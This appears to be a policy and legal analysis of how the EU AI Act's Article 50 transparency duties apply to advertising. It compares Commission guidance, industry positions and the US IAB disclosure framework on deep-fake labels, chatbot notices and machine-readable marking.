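### Ad copy

Ordinary ad copy mostly falls outside the text duty, because slogans rarely inform readers and product details, such as the capacity of a milk frother, are not subjects of public debate. EASA argues that all advertising falls outside the duty because ads exist to promote goods, services or brands. But a text that promotes a vitamin pill can also inform readers about a disease, and the Commission's exemption for ad copy does not cover health claims.

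The law firm Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* points out that campaigns often inform the public by quoting consumer surveys or statistics. Whether they need a disclosure then depends on the topic. Comparative ads resemble one of the Commission's examples of text that needs disclosure, a lifestyle website's article on how various diets affect a particular disease. Gleiss Lutz also mentions AI-written safety promises for an insurance policy.

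Advertisers can still use the exception for reviewed text, but the European Commission requires the reviewer to at least check the facts, and the company to publish contact details for whoever has editorial responsibility. The exception no longer applies if an AI system substantively changes the text after approval. That could easily happen when an agency adapts the text for other countries. ZAW assumes that someone always reviews an ad before publication. This is plausible for a poster, but less so for headlines that software writes by the hundreds and tests automatically.

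### Who has to label the ad

The deployer must label a deep fake. Under the European Commission's test, the deployer is whoever decides on the use of AI, which is usually the agency. IAB Austria, Austria's online advertising association, came to the same conclusion in a guide published with the law firm act legal Austria on 16 September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Agencies, not clients, usually carry AI label duty, IAB Austria guide says* that a brand can also become a deployer if it picks the tool or writes the prompts. So can a publisher that personalises ads.

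ZAW describes the responsible company as the one that uses AI to make an ad and then publishes it or has it published. This description fits a brand with its own studio, but it fits less well when an agency makes the ad and the client books the advertising space, because neither company does both. The Commission's test does not depend on who publishes the ad, so the agency may still have a duty even if ZAW's wording suggests otherwise.

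The brand and the agency may also both be deployers. Lewis Silkin thinks this is very likely where the client decides which uses of AI to permit and signs off the final ad, while the agency chooses the tools. The Commission exempts a brand that merely commissions an ad, but does not say how much control over the agency's use of AI would end that exemption. Brands therefore have an awkward incentive to stay uninvolved, because a brand that asks to approve every use of AI may take on a duty it would otherwise avoid.

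IAB Austria wants contracts to specify who decides on labelling, who adds the label and who bears the costs if it is left out. Such clauses can divide the work and the costs, but they cannot determine who the deployer is, because that depends on who actually controls the use of AI.

Guidance differs on whether ads from before 2 August 2026 need labels. Rijo reports that, according to IAB Austria, such an ad needs a label if someone publishes or serves it again after that date. Online, an ad is served each time it appears on a screen, so the rule could cover a video from June that kept running. The Commission does not require labels on deep fakes that deployers generated before 2 August, and ZAW's guide also exempts ads from before that date. An agency has good grounds to rely on the Commission, although labelling a long-running ad would remove the doubt.

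The final Guidelines did not end the uncertainty. Two months after the duties began to apply, Jürgen Bauer, who chairs the advertising trade association in Austria's Economic Chamber, said that companies still struggled to tell deep fakes from everyday AI-assisted production. He said they also did not know who in the chain would have to prove that an ad carried the right label (Schmoller-Schmidbauer, 2026, *Kennzeichnungspflicht bei KI*).

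## Industry standards for labels, chatbots and machine-readable marks

The advertising bodies want the industry to set its own standards, but so far only the US IAB has published detailed ones. IAB Europe's white paper calls for "sector-specific co-regulation", in which public authorities would help set the standards, but it proposes no rules for AI labels.

EASA's *Gen AI disclosure* (2026), a press release of 30 July 2026, announced more specific guidance for advertising that would prevent deception without tiring consumers and give companies legal certainty. EASA set no publication date and, as of early December, does not appear to have published the guidance.

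The US IAB (2026) released its AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework in January 2026 and a second version on 18 August. In the first version, it thanks contributors from its own staff and from companies such as Digitas and Condé Nast, but none from IAB Europe. The framework draws on the advertising code of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a model for many national codes, and on a paper for the International Council for Ad Self-Regulation (ICAS). According to the US IAB, both reject blanket labelling and favour case-by-case disclosure when AI materially changes how authentic an ad seems.

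### How the US framework works

The framework covers paid, sponsored and brand-controlled content. An advertiser first asks whether the use of AI creates a material risk of misleading consumers about what they are seeing, hearing or interacting with. The answer depends on the effect on a reasonable consumer, not on how much AI went into the ad. According to PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%* (2026), advertisers applying this test under version 2 consider whether the ad could mislead people about its origin or authenticity, whether AI affects the way it presents the product, and whether consumers would expect such techniques in ordinary ad production.

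The US IAB also lists uses that need a label, including images and videos generated from a prompt, photorealistic synthetic people in main roles, and AI replicas of dead people, even with the estate's permission. A replica of a living person needs a label if it shows events that never happened. Advertisers do not need to label routine retouching, obvious cartoons, AI-generated backgrounds behind a real product, generic synthetic voices or figures in a crowd. Licensed replicas of celebrities in ordinary endorsements and nearly all text are also exempt.

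Parts of this list are stricter than the test. In one example, a retailer generates pictures of its furniture from prompts without photographing the furniture or the rooms. The retailer must label the pictures, and the stated reason is that AI generated them, not that they would mislead anyone. FEDMA objects to similar labelling in Europe, based on the technique used, but such a rule is easier to apply than the test. AdExchanger's *IAB's new AI regulations give advertisers a starting point* criticises the first version for not addressing how hard it can be to judge whether a use of AI is material.

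If an ad needs a label, the advertiser adds either the words "AI-generated" or a sparkle icon. Version 1 preferred text, but version 2 accepts either. In a video, the label must appear on the first frame and stay visible throughout, which is more than Article 50 requires. A radio ad needs a spoken notice, repeated at least once if the ad runs for more than a minute.

The second layer is metadata, which viewers don't see. The US IAB wants it on every ad made with AI, including those that need no visible label. One field records whether the advertiser decided that the ad needed a label, and another records whether it added one. A publisher could compare the two to catch a missing label, but couldn't tell from them whether an advertiser had wrongly decided that no label was needed.

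The US IAB cannot enforce its framework. It encourages publishers and platforms to flag ads that lack a label, and it holds the organisation that creates the ad responsible. MediaPost's *IAB's AI Disclosure Rules Seek To Calm Regulators, Consumers* says that cynics may see an attempt to head off regulators. That reading is reasonable, since the US IAB itself lists the chance to "avoid regulatory mandates" among the benefits of adopting the framework early. It was too late to avoid regulation in the EU, where the AI Act had been in force since 2024.

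The framework and Article 50 cover much of the same ground, but often place the duty on different companies:

| Subject | Article 50 | US IAB's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Provider discloses, unless the AI is obvious | Advertiser discloses if consumers could mistake the chatbot for a human |
| Machine-readable marking | Provider marks the output and makes detection possible | Advertiser adds metadata about the use of AI and its labelling decision |
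| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer informs the people exposed | No rule in version 1 |
| Deep fakes | Deployer labels them | Advertiser labels listed uses that could mislead a reasonable consumer |
| Text on matters of public interest | Deployer discloses, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Generally no label |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None |

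### Visible labels in the EU

The US IAB requires a label on any photorealistic synthetic person in a main role, so its position on the coffee machine's synthetic spokesperson is closer to the Commission's than to EASA's. An agency that followed the American document would therefore comply with the Guidelines in this case, the most disputed in Europe.

An advertiser that follows the US framework could break EU rules when it uses AI to recreate a celebrity. In *Beyond Simple Labelling*, the ICAS paper, Shek describes a Cadbury campaign in India that used AI to recreate the face and voice of the film star Shah Rukh Khan. Small businesses could generate videos of him with a personalised greeting, and the campaign produced 130,000 ads. Under the US framework, such a video needs no label if the star has agreed and it is an ordinary endorsement, but in the EU each version would normally need one.

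The US IAB acknowledges this conflict. According to Hello Partner's *How Does the Industry Get AI Disclosure Right?*, it reasons that an authorised replica doesn't deceive consumers because they know a celebrity endorsement is paid commercial messaging. But viewers can know that a star was paid without knowing whether he ever spoke the words. The US IAB tells advertisers in the EU to follow EU law wherever it is stricter.

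The US framework falls short of Article 50(4) in more ways than the two PPC Land mentions, licensed voices and licensed replicas. It requires no label for a generic synthetic voiceover, which might need one in the EU if it sounds real. The American test is also based on a reasonable consumer, whereas a deployer in the EU must consider children and elderly people if they are likely to see the ad.

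Version 1 of the framework allows icons that reveal their information when the viewer taps or hovers over them. The Guidelines require that viewers be able to understand a deep fake label without "performing dedicated actions", so the icon would have to be clear by itself. A sparkle alone may not be clear enough, since many apps use sparkles to advertise their AI features. Version 1 also waives the visible label for personalised versions of an ad where adding one is "operationally infeasible", but Article 50(4) contains no such waiver.

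An agency can leave some of the labelling to platforms. According to the European Commission, deployers may rely on a very large platform's labelling tool for ads on that platform, provided the tool produces a clear disclosure. PPC Land reports that Google introduced an AI label setting for advertisers in five of its products in July 2026. The agency would still need another way to label a video ad that also runs on a small publisher's website.

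### A brand's shopping assistant

The European advertising bodies say little about chatbots or machine-readable marking in their own papers. EASA's November 2025 contribution covers creative works and the definition of a deep fake, and its July press release is also about deep fakes. IAB Europe's paragraph in the white paper is about labels on content. The US framework has a rule for chatbots that can be used for comparison.

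Suppose the coffee company turns its chatbot into a shopping assistant that recommends machines and takes orders, and gives it the name Sofia and a photo of a smiling woman. Version 1 of the US framework applies to conversational agents embedded in advertising, so it is unclear whether it covers an assistant in the company's own online shop. Version 2 seems broader. According to MarTech's *IAB updates standard for disclosing AI in ads*, companies should identify a chatbot as AI when consumers could reasonably mistake it for a human representative, so Sofia needs a notice under Article 50(1) and version 2.

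The results may differ if the company replaces Sofia with a talking coffee bean called Beanbot. Few customers would mistake a cartoon bean for a member of staff, so the US rule might not require a notice. The European Commission allows the exception for obvious cases only when there is "almost no doubt left", and providers cannot use it if vulnerable people may have access and are less likely to recognise the AI. An online shop is open to everyone, and some customers might think a human was typing behind the cartoon, so Beanbot should have a notice too.

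Version 2 prescribes the label "AI-powered" for conversational agents. This label can meet the AI Act's transparency rules if it clearly describes the assistant. One of the Commission's examples is a voice assistant that introduces itself as AI-powered. A banner saying that the website's services use AI is too general, because customers could not tell whether the replies in the chat came from a person.

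After the first notice, the assistant must disclose again that it is AI if a customer asks or seems confused. The European Commission also expects periodic reminders in riskier contexts, including complaints handling. If the shopping assistant also handles complaints about broken grinders, it may need more reminders than when it only sells machines. An AI agent that writes to people or places orders must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting.

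The Article 50(1) duty does not cover a shopping tool that only shows a coffee machine in a picture of the customer's kitchen, because the tool does not count as interacting with people. Its images may still need machine-readable marking. The duty also does not apply when an employee uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it. It still applies if an employee is merely able to step in.

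The Act puts the duty on the provider, while the US IAB puts it on the advertiser. Even if a vendor has to build in the notice, the coffee company has good reason to check that its own website design doesn't hide the notice.

The Guidelines use the term "banner blindness" in their section on chatbots, where the Commission asks providers to fit notices to the context so that people do not get used to ignoring them. IAB Europe used the same term to argue against labels on ads, but the Commission does not treat habituation as a reason to leave out a required notice.

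### Marks between the generator and the published ad

The company behind an image generator can mark a product photo with metadata or a watermark. Metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, and the US IAB relies on a metadata standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard adds a cryptographic signature so that software can detect tampering. A watermark is a pattern in the pixels that people cannot see but suitable software can find. Providers that sign up to the European Commission's Code of Practice combine signed metadata with watermarks.

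An ad needs both metadata and a watermark because several people and companies process it. A designer places the generated photo beside a price and saves the result as a new file. The agency compresses it for a dozen placements, and a platform may compress it again. According to PPC Land, the US IAB acknowledges in version 2 that saving a file again, compressing it or taking a screenshot strips out the metadata. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, but heavy editing can damage it and people can remove it deliberately.

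Article 50 does not require the agency or the platform to preserve the mark, although the European Commission encourages distributors to do so. The provider must make marks that withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. An agency could therefore strip the metadata by accident without breaching Article 50(2), though a contract may require the agency to keep it.

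The US IAB's two extra fields cannot replace the provider's marking, because they record the advertiser's decision and are lost as easily as other metadata. Version 1 also acknowledges that few companies use C2PA so far and that people have found ways around it. Even intact metadata may not produce a visible label. PPC Land reports that platforms mainly use it to label content made with their own tools, not ads that come from outside. If the ad is a deep fake, a label in the picture itself is safer.

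Text is harder to mark. Metadata is lost when someone copies words from a chatbot into a layout. A text watermark makes the language model more likely to produce certain words, which creates a statistical pattern that software can detect. Short texts contain too few words for a reliable pattern, and a copywriter may erase the pattern by rewriting the draft. Under the Guidelines, the marking duty does not cover single words or image captions, but it does cover a long AI-generated product description, even though shoppers need no visible label.

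### The technology associations' objections

Marking costs fall mainly on technology companies, and their associations complained most strongly. BSA, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and ITI sent the Commission a joint statement about the draft Guidelines on 3 July 2026. Neither IAB Europe nor EASA signed it.

The four associations argued that putting several marks on the same output would raise costs without meaningfully improving protection, and that one mark should be enough for lower-risk content. They gave no cost figures. They also called text watermarking immature. Many companies build their products on another company's model and cannot add a text watermark themselves, because they have no access to the step that selects each word. An advertising technology company that sells a copywriting tool built this way would have the same problem.

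The final Guidelines partly meet these objections. The European Commission allows a single marking technique if the overall solution meets the Act's quality requirements. A company may rely on the model provider's marking, and nobody has to use technology that is not yet available. AI translations need no mark, but summaries do. The Commission accepts less robust metadata on its own only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. That exception does not help with ads, which companies make to distribute.

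The associations also objected to the order of the duties, saying that the draft encouraged deployers to apply marking before the December deadline, possibly before providers had equipped their systems for it. The objection is reasonable for machine-readable marks, which an agency can hardly add if its generator does not support them. It is weak for visible labels, because an agency knows when it has generated a synthetic spokesperson and can add a label without any mark in the file.

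The associations asked for much the same on visible labels as the advertising bodies. They wanted the definition of a deep fake to cover only depictions of things that exist, and to exclude content made with the consent of the person it depicts. The Commission adopted neither proposal. The associations also wanted the Commission to accept disclosures in contextual menus or product details, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule that viewers should not have to do anything to see the label.

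### Whether self-regulation is enough

Shek makes the fullest case for relying on existing advertising rules. He works for the Advertising Association, a British trade body, and is EASA's industry vice-chair. Like FEDMA, he argues that existing rules already cover misleading ads, whatever tools an advertiser uses. In his view, a special labelling duty would make sense only if generative AI posed a special problem. He still wants labels where AI materially affects what a reasonable consumer understands or decides.

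He complicates the argument by noting that generative AI needs far less skill than computer graphics and works much faster, and that its scale and realism could make it more harmful than other synthetic content. He answers that the danger depends on the use, and that the main concern in advertising is misleading consumers, which the existing rules cover. That answer works for an exaggerated claim about a coffee machine, but not for a synthetic spokesperson whose claims are true, because those rules may not require a label.

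Self-regulation has advantages over Article 50. It covers deceptive ads made by people as well as by AI, and it can judge the whole ad rather than only its images or voices. The 28 national self-regulatory organisations in EASA have decades of experience enforcing advertising codes. They can often deal with a complaint faster than a court, although EASA's press release gives no figures for how long they take.

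However, the codes and the means of enforcing them differ between countries. A company that belongs to no trade association and cares little about bad publicity has less reason to obey a ruling than a well-known brand. Complaints also come after people have seen the ad, and viewers who mistake a synthetic person for a real one have no reason to complain. Article 50 therefore requires the information at first exposure.

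The UK's system is closer to the industry's preference. RPC's *European Commission consults on Code of Practice on AI transparency obligations* explains that the Advertising Standards Authority, the British self-regulator, asks whether leaving out a disclosure would mislead the audience. The coffee company might therefore need to label its spokesperson in Dublin but not in London. An industry code cannot remove that difference, because it cannot override a legal duty. The US IAB (2026) accepts this in its announcement of version 2, writing that regulation "takes precedence over industry self-regulation".

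EASA reads the Code of Practice as "allowing for complementary sectoral standards" and points out that companies may comply with Article 50 by means other than the Code. Guidance for advertisers could usefully specify where a label goes in a six-second video, or how a radio ad should disclose a cloned voice. But a complementary standard does not replace the Code. Baker McKenzie's *New EU guidance on AI transparency* warns that companies that choose another approach may face greater scrutiny.

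The protection EASA's guidance can offer will also depend on how it defines a deep fake. In the press release announcing the guidance, EASA regretted that the Guidelines tend to extend the term beyond the wording of the Act. If the guidance keeps to EASA's narrower reading, an agency could follow it and still publish an ad that the authorities regard as an unlabelled deep fake.
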